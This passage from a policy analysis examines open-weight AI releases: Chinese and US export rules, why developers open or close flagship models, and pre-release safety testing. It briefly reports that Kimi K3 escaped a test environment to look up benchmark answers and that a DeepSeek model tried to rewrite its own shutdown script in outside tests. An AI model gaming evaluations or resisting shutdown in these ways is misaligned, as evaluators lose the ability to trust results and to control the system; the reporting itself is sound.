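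The controls are much stricter for the most sensitive systems. Companies could not export a large model that was trained on "core" national data and provides a service, or a high-performing agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work. The ban presumably also covers publishing these systems.

Chinese scholars had proposed something similar. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and keep the most sensitive technology closed. The October draft also has levels, but it bans models for their data and intended use rather than for high capability alone.

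Moonshot needed no permission under export law to publish K3. Under the draft, it would need an automatic licence for a similar release and would have to report the release first. The ministry says companies will be able to export almost as soon as they report. But once the procedure exists, the government can use it to delay or refuse a particular release, and it might do so if models became much more dangerous.

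While the draft is under review, companies have to register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad. The first results suggest officials are letting releases through. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed later that month, but no public evidence connects that decision to the rules.

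### What Washington wants from open models

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House gave several reasons for wanting open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed developer, and businesses and agencies can use them with data they cannot send outside their organizations. Researchers need weights for rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value", so the White House wanted leading open models "founded on American values."

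The plan let each developer choose whether to release its models openly. The government would make openness easier, for example by giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models, but the plan did not offer to pay for a flagship open model. It also directed the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

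US policy on open weights was already fairly permissive. In July 2024 the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but the rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the US government still had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

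Pressure for restrictions increased when Kimi K3 came out. Independent testers ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on several combined benchmarks, and its release reopened the debate, according to AKE (2026), a risk consultancy. By late July, people in Washington were discussing banning open-weight models from particular countries or labelling models by country of origin. Trivium China, a research firm, observed that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad while Washington was moving to limit their entry into the US.

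The US government's existing tools are better suited to restricting chips than weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send Zhipu goods, software or technology. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy chips, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading its GLM models. American pressure has continued, and on 21 October 2026 China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

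### Restrict Chinese models or compete with them?

People who want to restrict Chinese open models first cite security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that DeepSeek's open models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones, and companies may not notice a flaw in a model they have built into their products. A ban would also protect American open models from Chinese competition at home. Amazon and Meta, for example, could win customers for Ergo and Muse Spark Open more easily if Kimi were not available.

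But many American companies already rely on Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service because it is cheap and good enough. Luong also repeats a venture capitalist's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure is probably far too high for all start-ups but may be closer for those that use open models. A ban would make these companies pay more or accept a weaker model, while their competitors in Europe and Asia kept using the Chinese models.

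A ban would also do nothing about China's influence elsewhere. A ministry in Indonesia or Kenya could still download Qwen, and would have no better American alternative. Better American open models would do more than restrictions to secure the geostrategic value described in the Action Plan. Security is a stronger reason for limits, but those limits can be narrow. For example, several federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from their own devices in 2025.

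Closed developers largely agree with Zuckerberg's request for looser rules on training data, but not with his request on distillation. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works, also citing competition with China. The main opponents of looser rules are authors, publishers and other copyright holders.

Anthropic and OpenAI want stricter rules on distillation, and they forbid customers to use a model's answers to train a competing one. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting capabilities from Claude, and OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models, according to a news report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. These complaints are about Chinese companies, but they are also arguments against what Meta wants.

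If Chinese developers distil Claude while American open-weight developers obey Anthropic's terms, which forbid it, the American open models will be worse than they could be. The US government could try to stop the Chinese companies, but this is difficult because they can use false accounts and foreign intermediaries. It could instead let American companies distil too. That would be easy, but it would reduce what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from expensive research, and they might then spend less on the frontier models that other developers learn from.

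Meta's interests are also less clear than they were, because it now sells Muse Wonder as a closed model and a general right to distil would let rivals distil it. A right limited to developers who publish their weights would suit Meta better, since Meta could use it for its open models, but such a rule would be hard to justify for a company that releases both open and closed models.

Closed developers sometimes defend open weights too, as OpenAI did when it signed the July 2026 letter against American restrictions on them. A closed developer can accept free models that are months behind its own and still object strongly to the methods that keep the gap that small.

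### Sovereignty in Europe and elsewhere

For countries without a leading developer, the main attraction of open weights is sovereignty, meaning that these countries keep access even if a foreign supplier or its government decides to cut them off.

Zhang and a co-author, as summarized by Cheung and Wang, identify three problems with a foreign closed model: data goes abroad, nobody in the country can inspect the model, and the owner can switch it off. They argue that a domestic closed model solves the first two problems but not the third. Holding the weights solves all three. A private copy is enough, as Mistral's contracts show, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally give customers copies of their best models. A government that wants the weights of a strong model therefore usually has to choose between Mistral and whatever other companies have published.

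The risk of losing access became more concrete in June 2026, during a controversy over the availability of Anthropic's models. Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2 and used the controversy to advertise it, writing that "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable." Its shares rose more than 30% in a day, according to Fortune (2026). Investors evidently expected worried customers to look for models that nobody could withdraw.

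A government does not have to use an open model every day to benefit. It can buy the best closed model and keep an open one ready as insurance. Suppose there is a probability q each year that it loses access, that each month without a model costs L, and that the open model would shorten the interruption by M months. The insurance is worth its yearly cost F if

q × L × M > F

As an invented example, if q is 2%, L is €10 million and M is 11 months, the government should be willing to pay up to €2.2 million a year for computers and staff to keep the open model ready. A small risk can therefore justify keeping a copy, but not necessarily giving up a better closed model.

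Open weights give a government only limited insurance. The government still needs chips, and most of the best ones come from American companies that must follow American export rules. A downloaded model also stops improving while rivals move to better models, so the government still depends on somebody to publish a newer one.

Europe gets its best open-weight models mostly from Chinese developers. In August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, and media reports said several European firms were using Chinese models, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), published by the Bank of Finland. This makes the firms less dependent on American suppliers, but they will need new Chinese releases to keep up. China's draft rules would let Beijing decide whether those releases continue.

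The European Union encourages openness mainly through exemptions. Its AI Act of 2024 excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some of the documentation required of others, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. By Luong's figures, Qwen3-Max exceeded that threshold in 2025, so the exemption mostly helps developers of smaller models. China's proposed threshold for restricted models is ten times higher.

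The European Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences limit commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. A developer that uses a revenue gate like Moonshot's therefore loses part of its legal advantage in Europe. This probably matters little to Moonshot, but it gives European start-ups a reason to use a standard licence.

European governments have also paid for some open models. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build models for European languages, has a budget of about €37 million, partly from the EU. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with published training data and code. These projects serve languages that companies neglect and let researchers study the whole training process, but their budgets are far too small to produce a flagship model.

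Abu Dhabi has gone further through its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute, which published the Falcon models in 2023, when few open models were as good. Falcon is a much clearer case than Qwen or Kimi of a state directing releases, because the state paid for the model and did not need to earn the money back. Falcon brought the emirate attention for a while, but Llama and Qwen soon overtook it.

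Most governments have less reason to compete. They can download a Chinese or American model for free, adapt it to their own languages and replace it when a better one appears. Together they have a strong interest in continued releases, but each can leave the funding to others, and none has much influence over whether Alibaba or Meta publishes its next model.

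## Do followers close their best models once those models can be sold?

Most governments have little influence over whether a follower publishes its next model, so the decision depends mainly on the company's own calculation. The release condition suggests that a follower will publish while it is behind and stop as it catches up, because customers will then pay for what it used to give away. He also expects Chinese companies as a whole to have stronger reasons to protect their weights if they close the gap.

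### Seven developers compared

The table shows what seven followers did with their flagship models. For MiniMax, it includes a model from the faster Flash line because the release dates are clear.

| Developer | Model | Weights | Wait after paid launch | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 (Jul 2024) | Open | No paid launch | 71 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (Jul 2026) | Closed | – | 6th of 8 |
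| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (Aug 2026) | Open | About 10 weeks | – |
| Meta | Muse Wonder (Oct 2026) | Closed | – | Below Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max (2026) | Closed | – | 8th of 8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (Aug 2026) | Open | Under 2 weeks | Just below Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (Nov 2026) | Closed | – | – |
| DeepSeek | R1 (Jan 2025) | Open | None | 130 days |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (Apr 2026) | Open | – | More than 13 points |
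| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | Open | None | 2nd, behind GPT-5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | Open | 11 days | 95 days; 3rd of 8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Oct 2026) | Open | 12 days | 64 days |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | Open | – | 5th of 8 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 (Nov 2026) | Promised | No date given | – |
| MiniMax | M2 (autumn 2025) | Open | – | More than 6 points |
| MiniMax | M3.1 Flash (Oct 2026) | Open | 4 days | – |
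| Mistral | Medium 3 (May 2025) | Closed | – | – |
| Mistral | Large 3 (Dec 2025) | Open | None | No better than free Chinese models |
| Mistral | Large 4 (Oct 2026) | Promised | – | – |

The distances in days are release-day figures from Raschka, who covers only open-weight models. The places out of eight come from Lambert's July 2026 ranking of developers by their best model. The points and the other comparisons come mostly from the Artificial Analysis index. A dash means there is no reliable figure or the question does not apply.

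Lambert's ranking gives the fairest comparison, because it includes open and closed models on the same date. Anthropic and OpenAI came first, followed by Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Zhipu, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Of the four developers in the table that he ranked, the two closest to the frontier were publishing their flagship models and the two furthest away were keeping theirs closed, which is the opposite of the simple prediction.

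Habibi's version of the prediction, that developers close models that are well ahead of the free ones, fits the evidence better. It fits Mistral, which sold closed models in 2024 and opened Large 3 when free Chinese models were at least as good. It also fits Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max just after Kimi K3 appeared. But it doesn't explain why Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, since Lambert ranked that model below two open-weight ones.

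The release condition suggests that the sales a company gives up by releasing a model's weights will jump when that model overtakes the best closed one. This is its sharpest prediction, but it remains untested because none of these developers has clearly reached that point.

Some developers compromise by selling a model for a short time before publishing its weights. Moonshot had K3 to itself for 11 of the 99 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it. Usage can be heavy in the first days. MiniMax said that M3.1 Flash processed more than 100 trillion tokens in 72 hours, according to 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash开源* (2026). Zhipu has gone further with GLM-5.4 by promising to release the weights without setting a date, which lets it see how well the model sells first. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Zhipu offered the model to subscribers on 23 November and promised to open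 the paid interface after a safety assessment and to release the weights responsibly.

### The spring closings and the summer releases

In spring 2026, Chinese developers seemed to be giving up on open flagships. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that they could no longer afford them. Alibaba had just launched two closed Qwen models, and Zhipu had announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed too. Tencent and Baidu sold their flagships only through their own services, although Baidu had released older models openly. The leading Chinese video models, from ByteDance and Kuaishou, were also closed.

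ChinaTalk's explanation was that American developers had far more money. Investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, and roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Western venture capital, six times the size of China's, was going only to American developers. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor whose $20 million had helped Alibaba get started, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. ChinaTalk doubted that Beijing, which preferred to spend on chips, would make up the difference.

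Some of these examples were weak evidence of a retreat. ByteDance had always kept its models closed, and GLM-5-Turbo was a side product, while Zhipu's main GLM line stayed open. In an April Taipei Times column, Catherine Thorbecke made the more cautious forecast that Chinese developers would mix open and closed models, because they needed revenue but would lose too much by abandoning openness.

Large open releases followed in the summer. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot published K3 in July, and Alibaba opened a Max model for the first time in August. MiniMax released H3, its first open model for generating video and other media, on 31 July, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax，拼命游过斩杀线*. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, including one from Tencent.

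These releases contradict ChinaTalk's forecast more than its explanation, because Chinese developers were no longer so short of money. Moonshot alone raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). If a lack of money makes companies close their models, new money should make them more willing to open them. Openness may have helped bring in this money, since free models had made these companies famous.

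By the end of the year, Thorbecke's forecast looked the most accurate. In October and November, Moonshot and MiniMax published new weights, Alibaba closed its flagship model again, and Zhipu delayed its release.

### Why did Moonshot open Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 is the hardest case for the prediction because customers were willing to pay for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 57 at launch, third overall and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, scored 51.

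Moonshot priced K3 accordingly, at $15 per million output tokens, even though it had already promised to release the weights. That was nearly four times the price of Kimi K2.6. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, nearly as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32.

The revenue gate helps explain this. Willison noted that seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter on the day of its release, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence may have kept the price up, though a shortage of chips could have had the same effect. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) attributes weak price competition among hosts to Anthropic and OpenAI buying so much of the available computing capacity.

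But the revenue gate can't be the whole explanation, because Moonshot had already opened a model ranked this highly. It released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, eight months before it introduced the gate. Artificial Analysis ranked that model second in the world, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025).

K3 is expensive to run, which discourages most customers from hosting it themselves and also makes the revenue gate more effective. Many of the companies that can run the model cheaply are hosts large enough to need an agreement. A revenue gate on a small model would be much less effective, since thousands of small hosts could run it without reaching the threshold.

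Moonshot's shortage of computers probably mattered most. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built.

How much a release costs Moonshot depends on the size of the shortage. Suppose customers want D units of a model a day, Moonshot can serve M of them, and other hosts take h after the release. Moonshot loses no sales as long as

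D − h ≥ M

For example, if customers want 100 units and other hosts take 30, the remaining 70 still exceed the 60 that Moonshot can serve, so the release costs it no sales. If Moonshot had enough computers to serve 90, the release would cost it 20 units in sales. Moonshot will presumably spend much of its new money on computing, so giving away its flagships will become more expensive.

Moonshot has continued to release open weights so far. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 in October on a later version of the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Opus 5.5. Moonshot sold it for half the price of Opus 5.5 and published the weights on the promised date.

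K3.1 Pro may be further from the frontier than this score suggests. Agent Arena ranks models by their performance in people's real work sessions, using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that after 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model but only 13th overall. If customers see the same gap, Moonshot is still a follower that has trouble charging the leaders' prices, and its openness is less surprising.

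### Quality, investors or training costs?

In 2026, Chinese developers' models became good enough to sell, their investors began to want revenue, and their training costs rose. Each change gives a developer a reason to close its models. Because all three happened together, it is impossible to tell from the general trend which matters most, but a few individual cases give better evidence.

Meta's case suggests that having a product to sell can be enough to lead a developer to close its best models. Meta closed its flagship models when it began preparing to sell access to them. Neither costs nor investors forced it to close Muse, because advertising pays for Meta's model training and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

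Zhipu and MiniMax, which had both gone public by April 2026, have kept publishing their models. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and MiniMax published H3 and M3.1 Flash. Zhipu also released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash when it announced the model in August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). These two companies are the best test of investor pressure, because they should have been among the first to stop publishing if shareholders wanted closed models.

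Shareholders may care more about growth than about whether a model is closed. Zhipu's shares rose sharply after it advertised GLM-5.2 as a model nobody could withdraw. But Zhipu and MiniMax both became more careful to earn money from their models. MiniMax now requires businesses that earn a lot with M3 to get its permission, and Zhipu is selling GLM-5.4 before releasing its weights. Investors may therefore have influenced the terms and timing of releases more than whether the companies release their models.

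Training costs should affect whether a company closes a model only if the company needs the revenue to build its next one, and Moonshot probably did. K3 has nearly three times as many weights as K2, although Moonshot said that better methods had made its training about 2.5 times as efficient. Moonshot responded by charging companies that host the model rather than closing it.

Several closed models were not especially expensive to make. Mistral kept Medium 3 closed but released the weights of the larger Large 3. Judging by its name, GLM-5-Turbo was a faster version of GLM-5, and it probably cost Zhipu little extra to make. These choices make more sense if the companies were protecting particular products.

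Developers can also limit the cost by improving a model they already have. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, according to 虎嗅网, and Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3. Zhipu's next release, GLM-5.5, will be a better test of whether high costs lead developers to close their models. Zhipu's managers expect to launch it in December with about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the company's current base model, according to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026). If GLM-5.5 is no better than the free Kimi K3.1 Pro and Zhipu still keeps it closed, training costs will be a more likely reason than quality.

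On current evidence, the best predictor of whether a company closes its best models is whether it has a product to protect and enough computers to serve its customers. Meta and Alibaba have both, while Moonshot had too few computers when K3 came out. But this explanation was partly chosen to fit a few cases, so it might fail on the next one.

### Has Chinese developers' money run out?

In mid-2026, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year. He expected the effects on their models to appear three to nine months later. In a July interview, he said that some leading Chinese start-ups might eventually have to drop out.

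The first part has not come true for the best-known companies. DeepSeek's second funding round was set to be one of the largest by any private AI company (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan by listing in mainland China.

The reasons for Lambert's concern remain. In August 虎嗅网 estimated that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annualized revenue of just over $2 billion, compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors valued the three Chinese companies at about $188 billion in total, or roughly 90 times their revenue. These estimates rely partly on rumours, but even if the true revenue were twice as high, investors would still be paying mainly for future growth. If that growth is slow, the companies will find it much harder to raise their next funding rounds.

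Chinese releases also showed signs of slowing in the autumn. 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) reported that Chinese developers had released new models about every two months until the middle of the year but had since fallen behind the American pace. Zhipu's latest release came after a gap of nearly 100 days. The article attributed the slowdown to the investment climate and a shortage of computing power. It exaggerated the lull, since Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October. A lack of chips could slow even a company with plenty of money.

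It is too early to judge the second part. On Lambert's timetable, if funding became difficult in December 2026, the effects on models would appear between March and September 2027.

Even if money runs short, developers might not close their models. A start-up that needs revenue may stop giving away its best product, but one that needs new investors may publish a model to get their attention. Moonshot did this after its first closed model attracted little interest.

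### Will somebody else always release a model?

Open-weight releases could continue even if all of today's leading developers closed their best models. Lambert argues in Interconnects that training a model near the frontier is cheap compared with running one for millions of customers. If existing developers stopped, another company or government could afford to replace them. ChinaTalk similarly argued in spring that a model somewhat behind the frontier may not cost much and gets more attention if it is free.

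Recent entrants are evidence for this argument. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model in July and another in November. Reflection announced its model in October. Amazon closed its main AI laboratory in July but released Ergo in December, which surprised the hosts of *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026). In China, the phone maker Xiaomi now has one of the stronger open-weight models, and The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other industries that have begun developing their own.

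The main objection is that money does not guarantee a good model. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a podcast that Lambert quotes, "It's not money, it's talent, man." He said most of the best researchers work at a few large developers, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had regularly fallen behind Chinese developers despite spending more. Even Amazon's Ergo was much further behind the frontier than K3.1 Pro.

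An entrant can save a great deal by aiming lower. Suppose matching today's frontier costs F and the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability halves every four months. A company that is content to match today's frontier g months from now will then pay

F × 2^(−g/4)

To use invented figures, if F is $4 billion, matching the frontier four months late costs $2 billion, and matching it a year late costs $500 million. Because the cost falls with delay, there may always be a company willing to release an open-weight model, even if nobody will fund one that is only three months behind. If Moonshot and the other Chinese leaders closed their models today, the best new open-weight models might be about six months behind, as Ergo is.

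New entrants can also change their minds. When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Lambert warned that much of the company's funding for open models would probably end. Nvidia reinstated him nine days later, on 23 November, and announced Nemotron 4 Super the following week. Still, the episode showed that a large supporter's plans can depend heavily on one person.

Whether followers keep releasing the weights of their best models may depend most on whether hosts pay them enough. Amazon released Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence, but Lambert said on the podcast that developers had yet to reveal whether such licences were working. If the licences bring in enough money to train the next model, a follower can release its best model and still earn money from it. Otherwise, more developers will probably withhold the weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

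## Do followers hold back models that could do serious harm?

The release condition includes only a company's own gains and losses. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer cannot take the model back. A follower may therefore publish a model that does more harm than good.

### Who pays for misuse

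Suppose a developer gains B from a release and expects to bear a share s of the expected harm H. It publishes if

B > sH

The release is good for society as a whole only if

B + U > H

where U is the benefit to everyone else who uses the model. Say B is $100 million and U is $200 million, and there is a 1% chance that somebody uses the model to cause $50 billion of damage. These figures are invented. The expected harm is $500 million, so the release does more harm than good, but the developer will go ahead unless it expects to bear at least a fifth of the damage. The developer also ignores U, so it may keep a harmless model closed even though many people would have benefited from it.

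Courts could increase the developer's share by making it pay victims. But a victim would have to show that the attack depended on that model, and the developer has no record of what people do with a model on their own computers. No court seems to have settled how far a developer is responsible for what strangers do with its published weights. Bankruptcy also limits a company's losses to what it is worth. If the developer in the example is worth $5 billion, its expected loss is at most $50 million, half of what it gains from the release.

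A developer with a bad reputation can lose customers. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Everyone knew which model was responsible because this happened in a test, but investigators may never find out which model was used in a real attack.

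Regulators can act before a model causes harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage systemic risks, and the European Commission (2025) offers a code of practice they can follow to comply. Governments have fewer options after a release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

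The Chinese government also has reason to restrain its own developers, because attackers can use a Chinese model against Chinese targets. China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology that generates malicious software and restrict tools that search for software flaws. The stated reason is the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's July speech called for security and control immediately after calling for openness, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

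### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot has disclosed more than most followers about how it made an open model less dangerous. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

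It then compared the result with a version that kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, and each model had three attempts per task.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, so Moonshot probably could not have removed much more of this ability without making K3.1 Pro worse at coding, which is what most of its customers pay for. Users can also restore some of the lost ability by training the published weights on security material.

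Even so, the removal put K3.1 Pro below V4.1-Flash, another open model, instead of above it. Moonshot's stated rule is looser than staying below other open models. The company aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which includes closed models. According to Maier, Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated computer networks, and neither model completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights.

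Moonshot's rule can delay dangerous open models, but it does not cap how dangerous they can become. In July, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well below the frontier, but that its safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive tasks. Three months later, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 in Moonshot's test and still met the rule, because closed models had improved too.

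Moonshot also had political reasons to look careful, since the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. But if it had only wanted good publicity, it would hardly have published figures showing how little the removal achieved.

### Testing before release

OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before anyone else did. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model for tasks related to biological threats, with web access, and for hacking challenges. The retrained models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

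OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

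Retraining a model is a much better test than asking the finished version dangerous questions, because anyone with the weights can try to train away its refusals. OpenAI was probably better at retraining than most attackers, but attackers can keep the weights for years while training methods improve. OpenAI was also testing a model weaker than those it already sold, so it had good reason to expect the model to pass.

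Meta faced a harder decision about Muse Spark Open, because the chemical and biological abilities of the first Muse Spark had worried its testers. In October 2026 Meta announced that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Meta's extra safety training may have weakened the model's dangerous abilities or only taught it to refuse. Meta did not explain which in its announcement, though the difference matters a great deal for open weights. Meta also said the full evaluation report would follow soon, so people could download the model before outside experts could read all the evidence.

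Thinking Machines involved outsiders earlier, giving four organizations access to its Inkling model before release. One of them, FAR.AI, tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Thinking Machines also retrained the model to find its worst-case abilities. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

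If every developer relies on this comparison, small increases in danger can add up to an unacceptable level. Suppose a danger score of 60 is unacceptable, the best open model scores 40, and developers are willing to publish anything up to 5 points above the best open model. After four releases, open models could reach 60, even though each added no more than 5 points.

DeepSeek partly addresses this problem in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. It now decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights. If it intends to release a model openly, it tests the model without the service's filters. In tests by Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

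DeepSeek assigns a model to one of three levels for each type of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control.

| Level | Dangerous ability | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, below the closed frontier | Analysis against fixed limits, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
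| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the limits |

The fixed limits, which DeepSeek calls red lines, could stop the gradual climb in the example. According to 凤凰网, DeepSeek also promises to record both how much risk a model adds by itself and how much it adds to the cumulative risk. But L1 models skip the red-line analysis, and the level of danger that counts as L1 rises whenever somebody publishes a more dangerous model.

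DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts only when it considers them necessary. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) questions whether AI companies will keep such voluntary promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

### Has any follower withheld a model for safety?

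There is no documented case of a follower keeping a finished model's weights closed mainly for safety. Meta's Muse Spark comes closest. The company's tests and Zuckerberg's 2025 warning support the safety explanation, but Meta was also preparing to sell the model.

Other possible cases are weaker. Alibaba does not appear to have given safety as its reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Zhipu has promised to publish the weights of GLM-5.4, which it is already selling, and its security review for GLM-5.3 applies to a model that anyone can already download.

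Safety work briefly delayed gpt-oss. Anthropic, which never publishes weights, has accepted a longer delay. 刘 reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that followers would release a model regardless of its risks. Until 2026, few had a model dangerous enough to make the question urgent, and a company can cancel a release without telling anyone.

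Future cases may also be hard to interpret. DeepSeek's strictest rules apply to models that match the closed frontier in a dangerous field, and such a model would probably be valuable enough to sell. If DeepSeek kept it closed, the reason could be either safety or money.

The company's next steps would be better evidence of why it withheld the model. Thinking Machines recommends starting with monitored access and vetted defenders, then opening a model further as defences improve. A developer that withheld a model for safety could follow this plan and publish the weights while customers were still paying for access, whereas one protecting its sales would wait until it had something better to sell.

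### How much danger does an open model add?

Supporters of open weights say that defenders need strong models too. Moonshot argues that open models help more organizations check their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The disagreement is mostly about models that do have such capabilities, and how much risk they add when closed models already have the same ones.

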